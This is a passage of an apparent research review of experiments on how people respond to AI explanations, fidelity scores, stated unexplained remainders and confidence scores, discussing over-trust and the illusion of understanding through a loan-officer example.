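Even a percentage that measured the right thing would be useful only if overseers responded to it sensibly. No known experiment compares the same explanations with and without a statement of how much they leave unexplained. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers either made an explanation worse without telling participants, to see whether they noticed, or told participants something about its limits.

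### Worse explanations with no warning

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people label 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first alone and then with help from an AI system. One system was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, only 3%. Each system came in three versions, which highlighted the four words that had most influenced its decision, four random words, or nothing. The 286 people in the final analysis each saw one of the nine combinations, and nobody told them how good the highlights were.

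The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words from the tweets and running them through the system again. The system repeated its original answer for at least 97% of the tweets when the genuine highlights were kept, and for 64% to 74% when random words were kept instead. Half the tweets were offensive, so a coin toss would have matched the system's answer half the time. By this measure, a developer could label highlights "26% unexplained" even if they had nothing to do with how the system works.

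Participants then answered 19 questions about their trust in the system. The average scores, where higher means more trust, were:

| System's accuracy | Genuine highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most. Random highlights reduced trust, compared with genuine ones, only for the system that was right 76% of the time. People who saw random highlights from that system also rated their understanding of it lower, at 2.9 out of 5 rather than 3.8. People trusted the most accurate system equally whether its highlights were genuine or random. The researchers suggest that the 76% system's three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people more attentive. If so, people are least likely to notice a bad explanation when the system is nearly always right, as it usually is when someone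 is watching for a rare but serious fault. Stating how much of an output is unexplained could help most in that situation.

The effect on people's behavior was less clear. The researchers counted how often someone dropped a right answer to follow the system's wrong one. With the most accurate system, this happened on 36% of the possible occasions when the highlights were genuine, 17% when they were random and 6% when there were none. These figures are limited evidence that good explanations cause over-reliance, because such an accurate system gives each person only about one chance to be misled. With about 32 people per combination, 36% and 6% correspond to roughly 11 people and two. The 76% system gave people more chances to be misled, and the corresponding rates were 12%, 13% and 11%.

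Random highlights did make people warier of the 76% system in other ways. People switched to its answer in 19% of the cases where it could have corrected them, compared with 27% when the highlights were genuine. They also more often abandoned a wrong answer that they had shared with the system (19% against 9%). Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable, so these differences only tentatively suggest that a visibly poor explanation can act as a warning without an accompanying number.

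Wang, Zhou and colleagues found no difference in trust between good and bad explanations in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. Their 30 participants predicted school students' grades with the help of charts showing which facts about a student mattered most to an AI system. The researchers edited the charts by hand so that some matched the facts' true importance and others were far from it. A third condition had no chart. Trust ratings were similar in all three conditions. A second measure, which the researchers call behaviour-based trust, was higher with either kind of chart than with none, but did not differ between good and bad charts.

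Despite its name, the second measure is the share of a person's decisions that were appropriate. Someone who distrusted a bad chart, ignored it and worked out the grade another way would score highly for trust. Taken at face value, the result means that bad charts improved people's decisions as much as good ones did. One possible reason is that the instructions also told participants to use the true importance of each fact, so they could have done well without relying on the chart. Each person also made only two decisions per condition, and the statistical test treated the same 30 people as three separate groups. This evidence is too weak to show that people can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. It also isn't direct evidence about the effect of stating how much is unexplained, because no participant saw fidelity as a number.

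### A fidelity score beside the explanation

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing a stated remainder. The researchers showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors a series of images. Each image had highlights on the regions that had supposedly driven an AI system's answer, and a score for how faithful that explanation was. The score was the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation's simple model gave the same or a similar output to the AI's, so a score of 0.95 means a remainder of 5%. The researchers explained the score to participants beforehand.

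The researchers made up both the highlights and the scores, which let them vary the two separately. The highlights fell either on the part of the image that an expert would look at or on an irrelevant part, and the score was either very high or very low. After each image, participants rated the AI on a five-point scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). They knew that each image came from a different AI and that every AI was 97% accurate.

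The doctors already knew how to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and the students did not. To check that any difference came from knowledge rather than from being a doctor, the researchers also taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The table shows how far a better score or better-placed highlights moved the average recommendation:

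| Participants and task | High score instead of low, highlights in the right place | High score instead of low, highlights in the wrong place | Right place instead of wrong, high score | Right place instead of wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Students, butterflies (taught) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
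| Doctors, butterflies (untaught) | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

People who knew the task relied mainly on the highlights. The most worrying result is the last figure in the doctors' X-ray row, which shows that even with a stated remainder of 95%, doctors were more willing to recommend an AI if the highlights covered the right part of the lung. An explanation with that score contains almost no information about how the AI works, so their confidence came from a picture that matched their own knowledge. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

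A low score did, however, reduce the doctors' recommendation by 0.82 points when the highlights looked right to them. The result (p = 0.0026) narrowly misses the corrected threshold for 36 tests, which is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014 (the paper misprints it as 0.0001). It would easily pass in a study with a single test. The doctors most needed a warning in this case, because the explanation was convincing but wrong. When the highlights were in the wrong place, the score had almost no further effect, perhaps because the doctors had already noticed a problem.

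Han and colleagues conclude that people without the relevant knowledge go by the score instead. The evidence for that is weaker, because only one of the four tests was significant, the 0.80 for doctors judging butterflies. Students judging X-rays barely responded to the score, although one reported using it for the lungs because they couldn't tell whether the highlights were correct.

The loan officer is in the same position as the doctors. An officer knows what a good reason for lending looks like, and a chart built on cash flow, debts and payment record looks like one. The doctors' results suggest that this impression will often outweigh the "20% unexplained" underneath, in which case expertise would make the number easier to ignore.

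But the doctors might have trusted the convincing, unfaithful explanations even more without a score, and no group saw the highlights alone to test this. The scores were also extreme, and an unexplained remainder of 20% is much easier to dismiss than one of 95%. Since every AI was 97% accurate, it might have been reasonable to recommend one regardless of how good its explanation was, so the ratings can't show that anyone trusted an AI too much.

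### Faith in numbers

Other people have given numbers too much credit. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) summarises *The Who in XAI*, an earlier study by Ehsan and colleagues, which compared how people with and without a background in AI viewed three kinds of explanation from AI agents. One agent gave reasons in ordinary language, and another described its actions without justifying them. The third gave only its Q-values, which are a system's internal estimates of how good each available action is, with no context to help people interpret them.

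Both groups had what the summary calls "unwarranted faith in numbers". People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand them. People without one took not understanding the numbers as a sign that the agent was intelligent. The researchers had presented the Q-values in good faith, but they point out that a dishonest designer could manipulate the numbers to gain trust in the same way.

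This supports the reassurance hypothesis, but perhaps not for a label like "20% unexplained", which is in plain English and discloses a weakness. A non-technical reader is more likely to misread that label, for instance as a one-in-five chance of error, than to be impressed by it. But attribution graph scores such as "Replacement 0.61, completeness 0.80" are about as opaque to an outsider as a list of Q-values, and an engineer who half understands them might take them as proof of rigour.

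Some people put too much faith in numbers, while Han and colleagues' doctors disregarded them. This may be partly because the doctors had a picture they could judge for themselves, whereas the Q-values were themselves the explanation. If so, a statement of how much is unexplained will most influence overseers who can't assess the rest of the explanation, and they are also the least able to tell whether to trust that figure.

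### Telling people about limits in advance

A developer can also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their experiment on skin lesions, in which each participant judged 15 AI predictions. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw uncertain predictions, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

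People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples. Their average trust rating was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67, and they estimated the AI's accuracy at 0.75 rather than 0.69. They had noticed the disclosure, since they scored 3.99 out of 5 on questions that checked this, compared with 3.40 for everyone else.

Most of the increase may have come from seeing examples at all. The group that saw the same sort of examples without the demonstration averaged 0.71, which is not significantly different from the 0.73 of the group that saw it. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, which participants answered after the task, the apparent increase disappeared once the researchers controlled for prior differences such as how readily people trust AI. These results don't prove that admitting a flaw reassures people, and the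 safest conclusion is that disclosing a real weakness did not make them more cautious.

It is also not clear that participants should have been more cautious. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. The weakness concerned altered photographs, so a person could reasonably decide that it mattered little for the 15 unaltered ones. An overseer could respond the same way to "20% unexplained", because they can't tell from that figure whether the current case is one to worry about.

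Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned in advance. The researchers used five sets of cases, with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions, and measured the gap between each person's ratings and the AI's performance on that set. For trust ratings, the set explained about 31% of the variation in this gap on average, and the type of introduction explained another 3%.

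Part of that contrast comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, the gap would be zero for people whose AI was right 70% of the time and 20 points for those whose AI was right 50% of the time. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in the gap, even though nobody had learned anything from it. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained another 5%. The researchers found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, so experience does not seem to be much of a substitute for disclosure.

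### Uncertainty inside the explanation

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) built the limits of an explanation into the explanation itself. Their AI scored wines from five chemical measurements, and a chart showed how many points each measurement added to or subtracted from the score. Two of the measurements were imprecise, so their contributions were uncertain. One version of the chart left out this uncertainty. Another printed a margin beside each contribution, such as −0.1 ± 1.0. A third "suppressed" the uncertainty by shrinking the contributions of the imprecise measurements and giving more of the credit to the others. The analysis covered 131 people, who each used two versions of the system and accepted or rejected 15 wines with each version.

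Printing the margins did not change trust, confidence or the number of right decisions, but people took 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3. Suppression raised average trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means slightly agreeing that the system is accurate and 2 means agreeing. These results would give a developer who wanted users to trust a system a reason to use suppression rather than print the margins.

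However, every prediction was correct, so the experiment could not show whether margins help by making people suspicious of wrong answers, or whether extra trust does harm. The researchers expect that suppression would also lead people to trust wrong predictions. Their result shows that margins don't necessarily make people distrust a good system, but it leaves open whether they help with a bad one.

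People also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the margins were visible, those who disliked uncertainty gave scores 3.6 points away from the AI's, compared with 2.1 for those who tolerated it. Interviews with 12 other people revealed a third reaction, in which one woman used the stated uncertainty to interpret the AI's explanation as supporting her own view. She thought a wine's low level of vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the AI had given it −0.1. Because the margin was ± 1.0, she decided that the true contribution was positive and raised her score for the wine by a point.

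An unexplained remainder leaves even more room for this, because it could be anything, whereas a margin belongs to a particular measurement. An officer who likes the haulage firm's owner might assume the missing 20% reflects the firm's good reputation. One who has had bad experiences with hauliers might assume it reflects the state of the industry. Both would then feel they understood the recommendation better than the chart allows. Neither hypothesis about the number predicts that very well.

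In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a system less when more of it looks doubtful. They showed 100 people maps of how two AI models had classified handwritten digits, with the uncertain cases marked and a few of them displayed. The models had the same accuracy figures, but people trusted the one with fewer uncertain cases more, rating it 2.9 on a six-point scale where lower scores mean more trust, compared with 3.5 for the other.

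That looks like a sensible response to a warning, but it could also favor the wrong model, since a model that never marked a digit as uncertain would have had the cleanest map. The researchers also meant people to notice whether the digits marked uncertain were the badly written ones. Of the 85 people who answered a question about how they had decided, 36 had gone by the amount of uncertainty and 29 by whether the labels made sense. The two models differed in both respects, so the ratings can't be used to separate these reasons.

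If overseers compare remainders in the same way, developers will have a reason to choose the measure that gives the smallest remainder. A developer with Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder could report a remainder of 10% instead of 38% without changing the system or the explanation.

A further 96 people in Newen and colleagues' experiment saw only accuracy figures for a pair of models. They were about as satisfied with this explanation as the people who judged the maps were with theirs, and trusted it about as much. The paper reports that the maps caused significantly more mistrust, but the result (p = 0.070) does not meet the paper's own 5% threshold. The two groups also saw different amounts of information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding uncertainty to an explanation.

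### A number that changes from case to case

None of these studies shows whether a number about a system's limits makes people accept fewer wrong answers. In a small experiment in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions despite seeing uncertainty scores, but the experiment did not test them without the scores. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison, but its number describes the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

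The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others also saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time. For one of these groups, the researchers built a second model to find the sorts of people on whom the AI tended to make mistakes. Beside each answer, this group saw the AI's accuracy on similar people, such as "82.5%". Although the paper is about an AI that explains its own weaknesses, participants saw only this percentage. The second model could also have given reasons why the AI might be wrong, but the researchers left these out for fear of overwhelming participants.

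The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers arranged for the percentage to be suitably low in half of these and misleadingly high in the other half. Compared with people who saw the AI's answer alone, those who also saw the percentage had 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when the figure was low, and 88% higher odds when it was high. (A group that saw the AI's confidence in its answer behaved similarly.)

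If people would have followed 70% of the wrong answers without the figure, those odds ratios would cut the proportion to 56% when the figure was low and raise it to 81% when it was high, for an average of about 69%. The two effects also offset each other in the real data, and how often people followed wrong answers overall did not change significantly. People who saw the figure did follow right answers more often, and their total score was 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 78.0% for those who worked alone.

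People responded to the percentage, but it protected them only when it was low for a wrong answer, and a misleading percentage was worse than none. Stating how much of an output is unexplained might work the same way if that share varied between outputs. But there is no evidence yet that the unexplained share is usually larger when the AI is wrong, and a small share stated for a wrong answer might do the same harm as the misleading percentages did.

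There are two reasons to expect a stated remainder to have less effect than Behzad and colleagues' percentage. The first is that "right 82.5% of the time about people like this" directly helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, while "20% unexplained" needs interpretation. The second is that their participants found out after every decision, including ten practice cases, whether they had been right, so they had some chance to learn how much to rely on the percentage, whereas a loan officer might wait years to find out whether a loan was bad.

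### The missing comparison

An experiment on the effect of stating the remainder would need at least three groups, all shown the same AI answers and explanations. The first group would see no number, the second would see the true remainder for each output, and the third would see those remainders shuffled at random among the outputs. If the second and third groups both accepted more answers than the first, seeing a number would be reassuring people whether or not it matched the output. If only the second group rejected more wrong answers than the first, without rejecting more right ones, people would be using the information in the number.

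The AI would have to be wrong often enough for people to have errors to catch, which rules out the design in *Show or Suppress?*. Some of the wrong answers should also come with explanations that look right to an expert, because the doctors in Han and colleagues' study were both most easily misled and most responsive to the score in those cases. A fourth group could see the same average figure on every output, which is closer to what a developer might publish for a whole system.

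It would also have to be much larger than most of the studies above. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers without the number and 35% with it. Researchers would need about 1,470 decisions on wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With eight wrong answers per person, as in Behzad and colleagues' experiment, that means at least 184 people per group. If each person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, it rises to about 440 people per group. Han and colleagues had 44 people in total, and Behzad and colleagues had about 55 in each group.

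## Experiments that compare felt with tested understanding

Overseers who believe they understand a system have little reason to worry about the unexplained part of its output. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand something, and tested understanding is how well they answer questions about it or predict what it will do. Experiments on AI explanations have found large gaps between the two, even when the explanations left none of the output unexplained.

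### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start. An estimate from two of the original studies puts the effect at about half a standard deviation.

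The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) questions the original explanation for this difference. The difference matters for the loan officer in the earlier examples because a chart of contributions looks like a list of facts. The officer can correctly remember that cash flow added 25 points to the haulage firm's score, but may not notice that the chart doesn't explain the mechanism, such as how the system would score a firm with the same cash flow and a worse payment record.

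*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists possible reasons why people overestimate their understanding, and two bear directly on stating how much is unexplained. One is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work. The other is that explanations have no obvious end, so it is hard to tell how much of one is missing, whereas anyone can tell when they have forgotten a fact like the capital of Peru. An officer who reads "20% unexplained" learns that the explanation is unfinished, which should help with the second problem. It may do nothing for the first, since "unexplained" is one more named part on the chart.

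### Loan explanations with nothing left over

Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Their participants played the lenders on a website that matches private lenders with borrowers. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The system combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependants. Facts that raised the estimate were shaded red, and those that lowered it were shaded blue. Participants could point at a fact to see the size of its effect. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%.

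These effects were Shapley values, so the explanations had no arithmetical remainder, though the display hid effects of less than one percentage point, so the visible ones could add up to slightly less than the total. People could also call up new borrowers, sort the table, and invent a borrower to see what the system would predict, which gave them better tools than most overseers get.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a researcher present. Another 107 people took part online, on their own. The online group began with about five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the system worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how they had done. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1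 meant that they could name the facts the system used, and 4 meant that they knew which facts mattered more than others. A rating of 7 meant that they knew how much each value counted and how the facts interacted. The average ratings were:

| Rating given after | With a researcher (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
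| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six questions, people chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 questions right on average. The group with a researcher got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, roughly what someone would score by knowing one answer and guessing the other seven. By the end, 25 of the 40 people with a researcher and 77 of the 107 online rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

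The two groups lost confidence at different stages. In the group with a researcher, average confidence fell by 0.65 when people tried to write an explanation, and by another 0.37 when they saw their results. In the online group, neither writing nor answering the questions made a significant difference, but average confidence fell by almost one point when people saw their results. The online group also spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8) and writing (6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9).

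A bank might require loan officers to write down why the system made each recommendation, hoping that writing will expose what they don't understand. But a hurried officer is more like the online group, and these findings suggest that such an officer could write the explanation and feel as confident as before. Only seeing their results changed the online group's minds, and loan officers rarely get that feedback. Haste may not be the whole reason the two groups differed, though, because Chromik and colleagues didn't assign people to them at random, and the groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether anyone was watching.

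We also can't tell from the low scores whether the explanations helped, because everyone saw them before taking the test. The test was also harder than the ratings might suggest. Someone who gives a rating of 4 claims only to know which facts matter most, and could be right about that but still put a borrower in the wrong 20-point range. Even so, people seem to have expected to do better than they did. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right, almost twice the average.

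A zero remainder didn't give people a good understanding of the system because it applies to only one prediction at a time. In the earlier Shapley example, the chart accounted for the firm's whole score, and the haulage firm's cash flow added 25 points to the average of 50. An officer might conclude that this level of cash flow is worth 25 points, and expect a score of 75 when the payment record is unknown. The system's expected score in that case is 70, because some of the 25 points came from the combination of good cash flow and a good payment record.

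Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants made mistakes of this kind while thinking aloud as they explored. All six noticed that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. Some remembered rules based on a few facts, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also had an effect.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

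The closest evidence on whether people notice gaps that nobody points out comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of AI systems that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Nearly four-fifths of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The systems were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation.

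Each person saw four kinds of explanation in random order. A feature importance chart ranked the medical measurements by how much the system relied on them overall. A decision surface mapped how one patient's prediction would change as two measurements varied. A counterfactual described a change that would have led to a different prediction, such as a lower glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The fourth kind showed the system itself, as a formula or a decision tree.

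For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed. The other was about something related that it did not show, so the right answer was always "impossible to infer". For the feature importance chart, for example, a statement of the second kind was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

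| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The system itself | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at recognising what the counterfactual left out, and worse than chance with the other three explanations. They were reluctant to say that they couldn't tell. That was the right answer to half the questions, but people chose it for only 23% of them. People who did well on questions about what an explanation did show were no better at recognising what it left out.

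Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. Participants found the feature importance chart and the decision surface easiest to understand, and were particularly bad at recognising what these two left out. But the study tested only four kinds of explanation, and participants were not significantly worse at recognising what was left out with either chart than with the system itself, which they found hard to understand. Only counterfactuals differed significantly from the system itself, so most of the evidence for a general rule comes from them.

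People who misread the gaps were also more confident than those who recognised them. The difference was statistically significant for feature importance and for the system itself, but not for the other two. Part of the difference may arise because people choose "cannot infer" when they are unsure. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times out of eight, compared with 1.88).

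Some of the wrong answers may have come from sensible background knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and could have used this to judge the statement about BMI true, even though the question asked them to rely on the explanation. An overseer can easily do the same. For example, a loan officer who sees that debt strongly affected a score will assume that more debt lowered it, and will usually be right. The assumption fails when the system has learned something strange, which is when the officer's judgement is most needed.

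A percentage would not have revealed these gaps. The explanations were accurate, so a developer measuring fidelity could have labeled each one "0% unexplained." People needed a sentence such as "This chart does not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk." Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits this way but didn't test it.

One detail of their experiment suggests that stating a limit may not be enough. The text beside the decision surface map explained that the other five measurements stayed fixed while the two on the map varied. Readers could have inferred from this that the map didn't show how much the other five mattered. Yet about three-quarters of people didn't recognise that they couldn't tell whether the two measurements on the map were the most influential of the seven. The text wasn't written to prevent that mistake, and nobody saw the map without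 it, so it may still have helped.

### Explanations from chatbots

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a chart and may create a stronger feeling of understanding. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how such explanations affect people's judgement of their own work. They had 559 people solve ten logical reasoning problems of the kind used in law-school admissions, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third saw a full reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and had to press a button to reveal the answer. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

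| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Estimated score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The group with full traces overestimated their scores the most. They thought they had done as well as everyone else, but they had done worse. The traces may not have caused this, because this group also used a different model. OpenAI did not make GPT-5's full reasoning available, so the researchers used the company's smaller open model gpt-oss-20b instead. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models could still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how well they answered follow-up questions.

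Comparing answers alone with answers plus a summary is fairer, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but not scores, and didn't significantly change how much people overestimated themselves. This supports the worry that an explanation can increase trust without helping people do better. But people who saw no reasoning still overestimated their scores by 1.74, so the result doesn't show that the explanation caused the overconfidence.

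Some of the overestimation may also come from the choice of problems. The researchers deliberately included problems that the models got wrong, and both models solved only five of the ten. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do well on such tests could reasonably have expected a score of about eight. But people had little idea how their scores compared with other people's. In every group, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.10 or less. People's confidence in an individual answer was little better as a guide to whether it was correct, with average discrimination scores between 0.56 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

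Asking people whether they are careful doesn't seem to identify those who are. In a questionnaire, participants who reported doing more to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when working with AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although the correlation was weak (0.18). So if a developer asks overseers whether being told how much of an output is unexplained made them more careful, their answers could be misleading.

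*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, is closer to Rozenblit and Keil's original procedure. It separates the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of reading its answers. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same answers without a chatbot, and a third had no material.

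The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings of their own explanations was largest in the chatbot group. That group's explanations were also less accurate than those of students who had read the same texts directly. Since the words were the same, the difference must have come from how the students received them. Perhaps a conversation feels like working something out, or perhaps the students read less carefully because they could imagine asking again. The groups had about 34 students each, so the result needs repeating. It also concerns explanations by an AI system rather than explanations of one. But if it holds for both, readers could overestimate their understanding more in a chat window than in a printed report, even if both gave the same explanation and stated the same unexplained remainder.

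### Would a stated remainder break the illusion?

None of these experiments told participants how much of an output was unexplained, so the effect of doing so on the illusion has to be inferred. The main reason to doubt that it would work is that readers don't have to do anything with the figure. Trying to explain a zip exposes the illusion because people get stuck. An officer can read "20% unexplained", accept it, and still believe that they understand the rest perfectly. Chromik and colleagues' online group had to write an explanation and answer eight questions, which takes far more effort than reading a label, and their average rating hardly moved until they saw their results.

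The results also showed people which predictions they had got wrong, with the right answers and an explanation of each. A stated remainder measures only how much of the output is unexplained, so it would be the same for an officer who had understood the chart and one who had misread every bar.

Some evidence points the other way, because people can lose confidence in their understanding of a subject without failing a test on it. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, a blog post that quotes Rozenblit and Keil, reports that warning people about a coming test reduced the later drop in their ratings but didn't eliminate it. Presumably the warning had made their first ratings more modest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that wording alone can have a similar effect. "How does this work?" can mean how to use a thing or how its parts produce what it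 does, and people may answer the first, easier question when they rate themselves. A label that mentions unexplained computation might remind an officer of the harder question.

A loss of confidence can also spread from one subject to another. In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, then said they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. If a reminder of ignorance can lower confidence about a different subject, it might also do so without being a test. But these people had all tried to explain something, and the paper notes that researchers don't yet know exactly how the illusion works.

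Stating how much is unexplained could even strengthen the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which people overestimated their knowledge of a subject more when they thought that others in their community understood it well. "20% unexplained" implies that somebody has explained the other 80%, which may make the officer more confident in their own understanding. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. An officer who could open the full explanation with one click might feel almost as knowledgeable as one who had read it.

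Stating how much of an output is unexplained would probably lower felt understanding a little among people who had assumed the explanation was complete, and have much less effect on people who were in a hurry or already sure of themselves. Even where it worked, it would bring felt understanding closer to tested understanding only by making overseers less confident, and they would be no better at predicting what the system would do.

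A prediction question might do more. Before approving the haulage firm's loan, the officer could estimate what the firm would have scored with two missed payments on its record, then see the system's answer. Chromik and colleagues used this sort of exercise, and 85% of participants who had a researcher present and 69% of those online agreed that the study had helped them judge their own understanding. The online version took 28.5 minutes on average, so a bank could use it in training but not for every file. Asking a single question on a few files each day would take much less time, though nobody has tested whether this works.

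## Experiments on stated confidence and reliance

A confidence score is an AI system's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Researchers have studied it more than any other number shown beside an AI answer, but it is an imperfect substitute for the unexplained remainder because it describes the answer rather than the explanation. The bank's system could be 95% confident about the haulage firm while the chart leaves 40% of the score unexplained, or 55% confident with nothing unexplained.

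Confidence scores are also easier to check and use than the unexplained share of an output. If a system reports 80% confidence in 1,000 recommendations, about 800 should turn out to be right, and the bank can eventually count them. Nobody can check "20% unexplained" that way. If people struggle to make better decisions with a confidence score, they will probably do no better with the unexplained share.

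### Trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time giving their own answer and then deciding whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar individuals. The researchers picked cases that covered the AI's whole range of confidence evenly. The AI was right on 75% of these cases, while people working alone were right 65% of the time.

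Showing the AI's confidence score had the intended effect on trust. People who saw the score switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The score had this effect even on participants who had to decide without seeing the AI's answer. But people who saw the score did not make more accurate final decisions than people who didn't.

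Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When it was low, people had good reason to doubt the AI, but they also found those cases hard and did no better themselves.

The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the system gets 45 of 50 applications right when it is 90% confident, and 30 of 50 right when it is 60% confident. An officer who always follows it makes 75 correct decisions out of 100. A second officer follows it only when it is 90% confident and decides the other 50 alone, getting 27 right, for a total of 72. The second officer's trust tracks the system's reliability better, but the decisions are worse. If the second officer knows the local firms well enough to get 35 of those 50 right, the total rises to 80. Stating a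 remainder, likewise, can improve decisions only if the officer does better than the system on the applications the officer decides alone.

In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with charts of Shapley values, which left nothing unexplained. The charts didn't lead people to rely more on the AI when it was more likely to be right, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell slightly. Only nine people saw the charts, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

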